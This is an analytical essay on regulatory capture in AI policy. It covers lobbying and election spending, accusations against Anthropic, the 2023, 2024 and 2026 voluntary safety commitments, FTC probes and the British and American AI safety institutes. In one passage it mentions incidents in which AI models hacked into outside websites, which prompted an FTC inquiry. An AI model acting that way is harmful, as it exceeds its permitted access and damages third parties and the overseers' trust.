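Their example of avoidance is federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on users' devices. In 2021 Google told the European Union that techniques like this would make it impossible, for some systems, to demonstrate compliance with the draft AI Act's dataset rules or to give authorities direct access to the data. The technique may well protect users, but it also gives a company a reason to keep inspectors away from its data.

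Yew and Judge use safety evaluations, the tests that measure whether a model has dangerous abilities, to show how companies change the law. Several developers promise to add protections once a test shows that a model has reached a certain level, which assumes that the tests are reliable enough to act on. But the same developers call the science of testing immature when governments consider legislation. Writing about a Californian bill in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI urged the US government in 2023 to concentrate on improving the tests. Yew and Judge argue that research makes the voluntary promises look rigorous, while the need for more research delays legislation. Companies also pay for some of the research, for instance through the AI Safety Fund, whose backers include Google, Microsoft,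 Anthropic and OpenAI.

The companies' two positions are less contradictory than this suggests. A test can be reliable enough to make a careful developer delay a release but too unreliable to justify a fine. It would be more damaging if the companies refused to say how reliable a test must be before they would accept a binding rule, but Yew and Judge don't examine that. They also don't claim that the tools protect no one. They show what companies asked for and how the companies would benefit, but they have little evidence about whether this persuaded officials.

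### The accusation that leading laboratories want strict rules

David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, has made the opposite accusation longer and more loudly than anyone else in government. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects his statements. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" that threatened American startups. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal to regulate AI through a body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, and blamed it on Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that new models would wait in line for approval and that the process would turn into "pure regulatory capture".

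The argument became sharper in September 2026, when Amodei called for the leading developers to slow down together and asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could discuss it. Sacks replied that they should go ahead without one, in a post quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow it down whenever they like. He added that both have commercial reasons to do so, since they could face huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. If they insisted on regulation as a condition of slowing down, Sacks would take it as proof of "another bid for regulatory capture".

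Two days later, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought such companies were asking for barriers to entry that would protect their position. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not directly name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

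*Against AI Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 Townhall column, explains how safety rules might shut out competitors. An audit costs roughly the same for any company, so a large company can absorb the cost and a startup can't. Legal liability for harm grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more. The columnist finds it telling that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for audits but did not mention liability.

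The details of an AI law matter more than the cost of the audits it requires. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year, which is 0.5 per cent of a $1 billion training budget but half of a startup's $10 million one. The startup would pay only if the law covered it, and a law that applies above a certain size of model or company would normally exempt it until it grew large enough to threaten the leaders. Meta, which the columnist considers the most exposed competitor, could easily afford the audits. It would struggle instead with a rule that an open model cannot satisfy, such as a duty to withdraw a model after release.

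The accusers also describe the market differently. Sacks described a duopoly, but Ferguson, a month before his warning, called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He cited new models almost every week from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling. Falling costs would give the leading developers a stronger motive to seek legal protection, but strong competition suggests that they haven't obtained it yet.

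### How the companies reply

In October 2025, Amodei answered Sacks's first accusation by saying that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed out that Anthropic had supported an exemption in California's 2025 law on frontier developers for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That support is decent evidence against the charge that Anthropic was trying to crush startups, because a company with that aim would want the law to cover them, but it doesn't rule out an attempt to burden a large rival.

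Amodei asked for what he called a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that antitrust experts and some smaller competitors thought existing law already allowed companies to cooperate on preventing catastrophes. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that they needed no waiver to talk about it. However, competitors who agree to release products more slowly take a bigger legal risk than those who share information about a security flaw, and a cautious company could want a waiver for that reason alone.

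Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape AI regulation. He runs a smaller competitor, so he has a motive too. So do many others who accuse people of capture, including investors whose companies would be cheaper to run without regulation.

Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI models are. Sacks accepts that loss of human control and mass unemployment are legitimate worries, but he thinks Anthropic exaggerates them. He told an interviewer for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that the fear was "becoming a panic". One would have to settle that question before calling compulsory testing regulatory capture. Testing would bring little but delay if Sacks is right, but if Amodei is right, it could prevent a disaster and also happen to favour Anthropic.

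### Metcalf's argument about exposure to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" (2025) that AI regulation is unusually easy to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper that raises the same concern, attributes three reasons to him: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

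These reasons fit the older theories. Officials must keep revising the rules for a fast-changing technology, which leads to the repeated bargaining that Lowi feared. They also rely on the companies' knowledge, as McCarty described, and the small number of companies gives the industry the advantage Stigler saw in concentrated industries.

AI's rapid change and outsiders' limited understanding of it may make regulators easier to influence, but they are also common reasons for wanting regulation. If AI changed slowly and outsiders understood it well, customers and courts could handle more of the problems themselves. So the case for a regulator may be strongest where companies can most easily influence one.

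Metcalf's reasons are good grounds for caution, but they can't show whether companies will push for weaker rules or for rules that only they could meet, since superior knowledge would help with either. They also don't show that capture would be strong enough to make regulation worse than no regulation. Leaving the companies unregulated would not reduce what they know or own. The argument mostly supports designs that reduce dependence on the companies, such as paying for technical staff inside government.

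### What experts told interviewers

Most studies of influence on AI policy examine what companies do, which is easier to observe than the effects of their efforts. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues is based on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked for universities, research organisations, think tanks or advocacy groups. One was a congressional staffer and another was a former staffer. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

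The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways in which companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Way of influencing policy | What it involves | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing power | 10 |
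| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing coverage through sponsorship and contacts | 7 |

Some of the experts gave examples of agenda-setting, such as a company publishing its own safety policy early, which can make that policy the starting point for a law. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details because they can produce more statistics than their opponents. A meeting with a citizens' group that objects to police use of AI, for example, may then focus on test scores instead of that objection.

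Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed rules that would hold back competitors, and two of them were sceptical. One said that AI developers had not yet made their products a commercial success, so protecting a market wasn't their goal. That reason had become much weaker by 2026, when Sacks could point to the two leaders' market share and revenue growth. The other said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. That argument still holds to some extent for frontier models, but less so for companies that adapt existing ones.

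Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. This counts against Sacks's accusation. A rule can keep competitors out only if it passes, so a company that praises strict rules in speeches and lobbies against them in private is probably trying to improve its reputation.

The counts measure how many experts mentioned each method, so they can't rank the methods by effect. Fifteen experts named agenda-setting and four named donations, but donations might have changed more votes. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. The interviews are from 2024, before the largest sums of election money arrived.

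Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy at the time. They also disagreed about what good policy would be, and together named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but the next most common goal in only seven. Without an agreed goal, it is difficult to say that a policy has departed from the public interest, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has already happened.

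### What researchers counted in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to map the industry's methods more systematically. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim". Two researchers then read each of 100 news articles and marked 249 instances of these mechanisms.

The team took 25 of the articles at random from a collection its experts had built while following news about AI regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, each around an international AI summit. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the experts' collection but in 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. The revolving door, in which people move between government and industry jobs, appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. A different mixture of articles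 would have produced a very different total.

The two readers of an article often disagreed at first. They marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, at least one in common in 44, and none in common in 35. They then discussed every difference and kept only the mechanisms both accepted. Such discussion catches oversights, but another team using the same list might well get different numbers.

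A bigger problem is that much of the list isn't regulatory capture. Ignoring existing laws and interpreting them in contentious ways were among the most frequent mechanisms, mostly involving laws on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. A company that breaks copyright law may do serious harm, but it hasn't steered a regulator by doing so. The researchers also recorded the arguments that accompanied the mechanisms. The most common, in 16 of the 100 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Companies have an interest in making that argument, but it is sometimes correct.

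Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. They still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which goes well beyond what 100 articles can support. Their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide for investigators, who could take one, such as private meetings, and check whether a draft law changed afterwards.

### What commenters cited

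Tran and colleagues tested a more specific idea, information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. They kept 2,664 comments from their 40 federal dockets and used a language model to find every source the comments cited. They then compared types of commenter, holding comment length constant.

Business comments contained fewer citations than those from any other type of organisation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were flooding agencies with evidence. At equal length, comments from government bodies, civil society groups, trade associations and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Only individuals cited less than businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate.

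Trade associations complicate the result because they usually represent companies. They cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses and relied especially on laws and government documents. A company might therefore send a short comment and leave the legal argument to its association. Counting the two together would narrow the gap, though the associations' citations were not unusually technical.

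About half of business comments cited the company's own work, a share that did not differ reliably from that of other types of commenter. Thirty-eight organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, made 55 per cent of all self-citations. However, 64 per cent of the research that businesses cited from their own work had not yet passed peer review.

This is evidence against only one narrow route to capture. The researchers did not check whether a citation supported the claim attached to it, and a long list of weak sources can mislead an official more than one good source. They also could not measure any effect on regulators, because many of the dockets had led to no regulation. A company that can explain its position in a private meeting also has less need to write a well-documented comment. The low citation counts could mean that companies have little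 influence on agencies, or that they exert influence elsewhere.

### Lobbying and election spending

The advocacy group Public Citizen, cited by Wei and colleagues, counted 120 per cent more people lobbying the US government on AI in 2023 than in 2022, and found that industry had hired 85 per cent of those lobbying in 2023. In Brussels, 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry. The trade association TechNet spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI.

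Company disclosures show that spending continued to grow. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million. Meta reported about $26 million, but that covers all its lobbying, including on social media and privacy. These totals don't show what each company asked for, and OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes wanted different policies.

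Election spending shows the split between companies more clearly. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. The group supports a light national framework in place of separate state laws. Meta set up its own super PACs. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

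The two sides backed opposing campaigns in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, while a group allied with Public First Action supported him. People who believe that companies keep rules weak can cite Leading the Future, which started with at least five times as much money as Anthropic gave, while people who share Sacks's view can cite Anthropic's $20 million. Both sums are good evidence of intent, but they don't show that a law changed, and companies' spending on opposite sides may partly cancel out.

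### How close the evidence comes to proving capture

None of these studies and statements completes the checklist from Carpenter and Moss, though some supply parts of it.

| Evidence | Standard for the public interest | Policy moved away from it | Industry acted and caused the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yew and Judge | Not defined | One exemption partly matches a company's request | Requests documented, effect not shown |
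| Wei and colleagues | 14 goals, no choice among them | Not shown | Experts describe activity, not its effect |
| Birhane and colleagues | Mostly assumed to be stronger regulation | Not shown | Journalists describe activity, not its effect |
| Tran and colleagues | Not defined | Not examined | Comments documented, effect not measured |
| Sacks and Ferguson | Open competition | Not shown | Requests and motives alleged |
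| Lobbying and election spending | None | Not shown | Spending documented, effect not shown |

Of the examples in these studies, the exemption in the first row comes closest to a complete case of industry influence. In 2021 Google asked the European Union to clarify that the AI Act did not cover open-source software, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. Yew and Judge point out that the final Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption is narrower than Google's request because it does not apply to high-risk systems, prohibited practices or uses that require disclosure to the public.

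Google had a clear aim and made a documented request for an exemption, which the law partly grants. But many independent programmers and non-profit groups also wanted such an exemption, so legislators might have included it without Google. Evidence that legislators changed the draft because of Google's request would considerably strengthen the case for Google's influence.

Anyone alleging capture would still have to show that the exemption harmed the public. Critics who want strong rules can argue that it is evidence of capture because it leaves some systems unsupervised. Those who fear entry barriers can argue that it guards against capture by protecting small developers from costs that large companies want to impose on them.

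A more recent American example has the opposite gap, because the policy clearly changed but there is hardly any evidence of who caused the change. Alberto (2026), in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, cites a New York Times report from May 2026 that the White House was considering an executive order to create a formal government review of new models before release. Officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plan. Trump then postponed the order, saying he disliked parts of it, and the White House made the review voluntary.

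The change appears to favor companies that prefer weak rules, though Alberto thinks Anthropic, one of the three companies with early access, had been lobbying for government oversight. If so, it may have got less than it wanted. He also infers that officials probably left the rest of the industry out of the briefings, which the Times did not report directly. The three companies' access does not show that any of them asked for the change. Successive drafts of the order and records of who requested each revision could show whether they did.

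## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

Governments have often asked AI developers for promises instead of passing laws. Companies have signed three prominent sets of promises, in Washington in July 2023, in Seoul in May 2024 and in Washington on 29 September 2026. Their effect depends largely on how specific they are and whether anyone checks that companies keep them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

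The Biden administration negotiated the first set of voluntary commitments with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes eight commitments. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to tell governments and each other what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that would let a thief run the model) and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

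The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market. On a literal reading, a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders had promised nothing about its models. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. No one was responsible for checking compliance, and companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

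### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold.

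No promise in the three texts is stricter than that last one. But each company set its own thresholds and had to involve its home government only "as appropriate", so it could raise an inconvenient threshold and still claim to be keeping its word. The signatories also agreed to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

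### The White House accord of 2026

The third text came from a company. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises that report and a later one from Politico. Zuckerberg talked to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner the week before the signing, then sent a draft to other executives. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win their support, and two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. The sources are anonymous, but Politico spoke to five people and confirmed Gold's account.

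Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. The single page commits each signatory to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
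2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They added that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

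Trump called the accord "morally binding". An analysis in the National Law Review points out that it has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge. It also sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method.

Most of the accord concerns who inside a company reports to whom, whereas the 2023 commitments specified tests and disclosures. A company could set up all four layers and still release a dangerous model if its board committee thought the problem was under control. The company would not have to tell the public what the auditor had found.

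| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it | The administration, in talks with companies | The British and South Korean governments, with companies | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials |
| Main promises | Tests, security, information sharing, public reports | A published framework, and no model above the company's own risk thresholds | Internal controls, a checking team, an auditor, a board committee |
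| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody officially, though companies report on themselves | The company's own team and board, and an auditor it chooses |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### What the companies could show for 2023

Wang and colleagues assessed whether the companies had kept their eight 2023 commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using wording from the commitments. For example, they asked whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats and whether it reported its models' limitations. They then searched for documents each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

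The average score was 53 per cent, or about 16 indicators out of 30. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the first signatories announced days after making their commitments.

Security of model weights was the weakest category, with an average score of 17 per cent. Each of the 16 companies could earn three points, and together they earned 8 of a possible 48. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all 8.

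These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged them to publish anything, and a company might reasonably keep quiet about how it catches disloyal employees. Some of the companies that scored zero on security do little model development of their own. The 17 per cent is therefore poor evidence that most signatories left their weights unprotected, but it shows that outsiders had almost no way to check whether they had.

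A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report within six months what they did to meet each commitment, which would help show whether they had changed their behaviour.

The companies were hard to score, which supports Lowi's complaint about vague mandates. The commitments did not say what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues had to supply the criteria. One promise, for example, was to "empower" trust and safety teams. A company could hire two people and claim to have kept it, because the commitment set no minimum number.

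### Companies that revised their promises

The Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing a safety framework, which made that part easy to check. About a dozen of the 20 signatories had published one by March 2025, the month after the deadline.

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it labelled experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them. The two sides disagreed partly about whether an experimental model that the public can use counts as deployed, and nobody had the authority to settle the question.

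A company can also change its own policy. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger. The company pledged to pause training if a model's abilities grew faster than the safeguards for its level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

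Anthropic's main reason for replacing its pledge was that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the political mood had turned against safety rules. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by hostile governments, might be more than any single company could provide. In place of the old pledge, Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public plan for improving safety.

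The argument about competitors is serious. Suppose three developers are a few months apart, and one pauses for half a year. Another company, which may have weaker safeguards, builds the dangerous model anyway, and the company that paused loses customers and influence. The pledge is therefore hardest to keep when the race is closest, which is probably also when a pause would matter most. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. And if pausing alone would do any company too much harm, that is a better argument for a law that binds all of them than for a softer promise.

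The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which Anthropic signed and which makes no exception for competition. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would announce the change publicly.

### Speed, flexibility and the FTC

One fair argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can agree on them quickly. Zuckerberg's idea became a signed accord within about a week, while the FTC's ill-fated rule on non-compete clauses took 16 months to go from proposal to final version. Companies can also revise a promise when the technology changes. The National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a detailed rule about how to build a model.

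In a commentary, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the FTC could punish companies for breaking their public promises, but only by charging them with deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act.

Under a policy dating from 1983, the FTC has to show that a company made a claim, or left something out, in a way likely to mislead customers who were behaving reasonably, and that the claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or did. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Most cases end in a settlement, in which the company accepts an order that often lasts 20 years and can be fined for breaking it.

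Privacy law developed partly in this way. The United States had no general federal privacy statute, but many websites published privacy policies, and the FTC charged companies that broke them. Facebook settled such a case in 2012 and paid nothing. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. The FTC can therefore secure large penalties, but it may have to wait for a second offence.

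The FTC's authority over deceptive claims works best when the claims are specific. If a developer tells hospitals that an outside auditor has tested its model, and there was no auditor, the FTC can compare the claim with the facts. If the developer says only that its controls are "robust", that could be hard to prove false. A promise made to the president also has to reach customers and matter to them before the FTC can treat it as deception. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it has probably not misled anyone, so Anthropic's change of policy would be difficult to challenge.

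Enforcement through deception law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises or none. The Cato commentary raises the question of what would happen if a new developer never signed the accord. Courts might treat the accord as the industry's accepted standard of care and apply it to all developers, but only after years of litigation.

Cato also worries about the opposite danger, that officials who dislike a company can decide its controls fall short if nobody has defined "robust". The accord does not specify whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action, or which penalties the government might use. Lowi would have recognised the problem, although he worried more about officials without a standard giving in to companies than about officials bullying them.

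### The FTC inquiry and the December timetable

On 30 September 2026, the day after the signing, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

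About two weeks later, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, its spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also planned to question senior executives under oath.

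The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies said about safety with what they did. But the inquiry can't count as enforcement of the accord, because it began in the summer, before the accord existed, and followed incidents in which AI models had hacked into outside websites. It could still show whether the FTC is willing to treat safety claims as it has treated privacy claims.

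Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as apparently more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. Members of the administration's task force met the accord's signatories on 3 December 2026 to set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

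| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The timetable improves on the original accord, which had no dates. Outsiders will be able to ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that can't will have missed a deadline. Outsiders will find it harder to judge the "minimum internal standards", which the companies do not have to publish.

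### Bargaining without a statute

Voluntary commitments fit the first part of Lowi's pattern only loosely. The accord supplies no legal standard because no law backs it. But in Lowi's examples the state lent its power to private groups, as when the recovery codes of 1933 to 1935 made rules drafted by trade associations binding on their members' competitors. The six signatories of 2026 cannot bind anyone else, and each mostly decides how to run its own business, as it could before.

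The government still gave something up if it accepted promises in place of rules. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). This suggests that the administration saw the accord as an alternative to regulation, while the 2023 commitments were openly a stopgap until regulation arrived. It doesn't prove that Congress would otherwise have acted.

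The accord is a purer case of bargaining, the second part of the pattern, than most of Lowi's own examples. An executive wrote the draft, other executives joined him, and the president signed the resulting text. Even the recovery codes went through public hearings and boards representing workers and consumers.

The accord had no public comment period, and smaller developers had no part in it, as the Cato commentary points out. Neither did people whose bank or hospital an AI model might hack. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation non-profit Humane Intelligence, had objected to the Frontier Model Forum on similar grounds in 2023. In an interview for Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?*, she compared letting AI companies lead on safety to asking oil companies to solve climate change. She wanted any such body to include governments and civil society groups, and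 pointed to Meta's Oversight Board, whose members are paid by a trust and whose decisions bind the company.

Voluntary commitments fit the last part of Lowi's pattern least well. He feared arrangements that nobody could undo, but a company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its own pledge. The public, however, has no procedure for demanding a stricter commitment or for stopping a company from weakening one.

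This would change if Congress wrote the four layers into law. The newsletter AI Central argues that the prospect of such a law is the accord's real value to the companies. It claims that every signatory already has the four layers, so the law would be an entry barrier only for smaller competitors and developers of open models. The December timetable casts some doubt on whether the signatories already have all four, because companies that did would have little need for a deadline to hire an auditor.

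Meta's role also fits poorly with AI Central's theory. Meta has released many open models, so it would be odd for it to write a plan to shut such models out. Its authorship better fits the opposite accusation, that companies make mild promises to head off stricter laws. AI Central itself observes that the accord's requests fall short of what Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly demanded that September, which also fits that accusation.

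Much would depend on how Congress wrote the law. The National Law Review suggests that regulators could set minimum standards for auditors' independence, testing methods and reporting. Outsiders could then compare a company's conduct with those standards. A law that only repeated the accord's call for "robust" controls would make the companies' bargain binding on their competitors without clarifying what it requires.

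## Government AI safety institutes

The AI safety institutes would be the obvious public bodies to check whether companies keep their voluntary commitments. Britain and the United States each set one up in November 2023, and both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the American one has been renamed twice.

AI companies helped to prompt the creation of the British institute. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, how quickly AI was advancing. But Sunak told the newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

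### Legal basis, money and staff

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. No statute sets out either body's duties or protects it from abolition. The British institute remains part of its department, although ministers once planned a bill to make it an arm's-length body, which would have been harder for them to direct, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*.

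Neither body can order a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute relies on companies' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this.

The British institute has much more money and staff than the American centre. The New York Times reports that it has £360 million of government backing and roughly 100 staff. The American centre received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports a $10 million loan spread over two years, and estimates that the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. That would mean the American centre has about 30 people.

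| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | Part of NIST, with no statute of its own |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a loan |
| Staff | Roughly 100 | Perhaps 30 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements, interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary agreements |
| Publication | Publishes many findings and keeps others private | Stopped in June 2026 |

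### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

NIST created the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The institute worked with more than 200 universities, companies and other partners, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It remained in place after Trump repealed the order in January 2025.

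That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and defend American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, objected that CAISI had become "industry's primary point of contact" in government, whereas its predecessor was also supposed to work with universities and civil society.

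Oduro concedes that civil society had already been losing ground under Biden. At the institute's first public workshop, in November 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked NIST to have every group consider problems such as discrimination, but NIST instead turned the society group into one on safety and security. Lutnick's change still mattered because CAISI now had to test an industry and also represent that industry's interests abroad. Lowi had criticised the Department of Agriculture for being similarly close to farmers.

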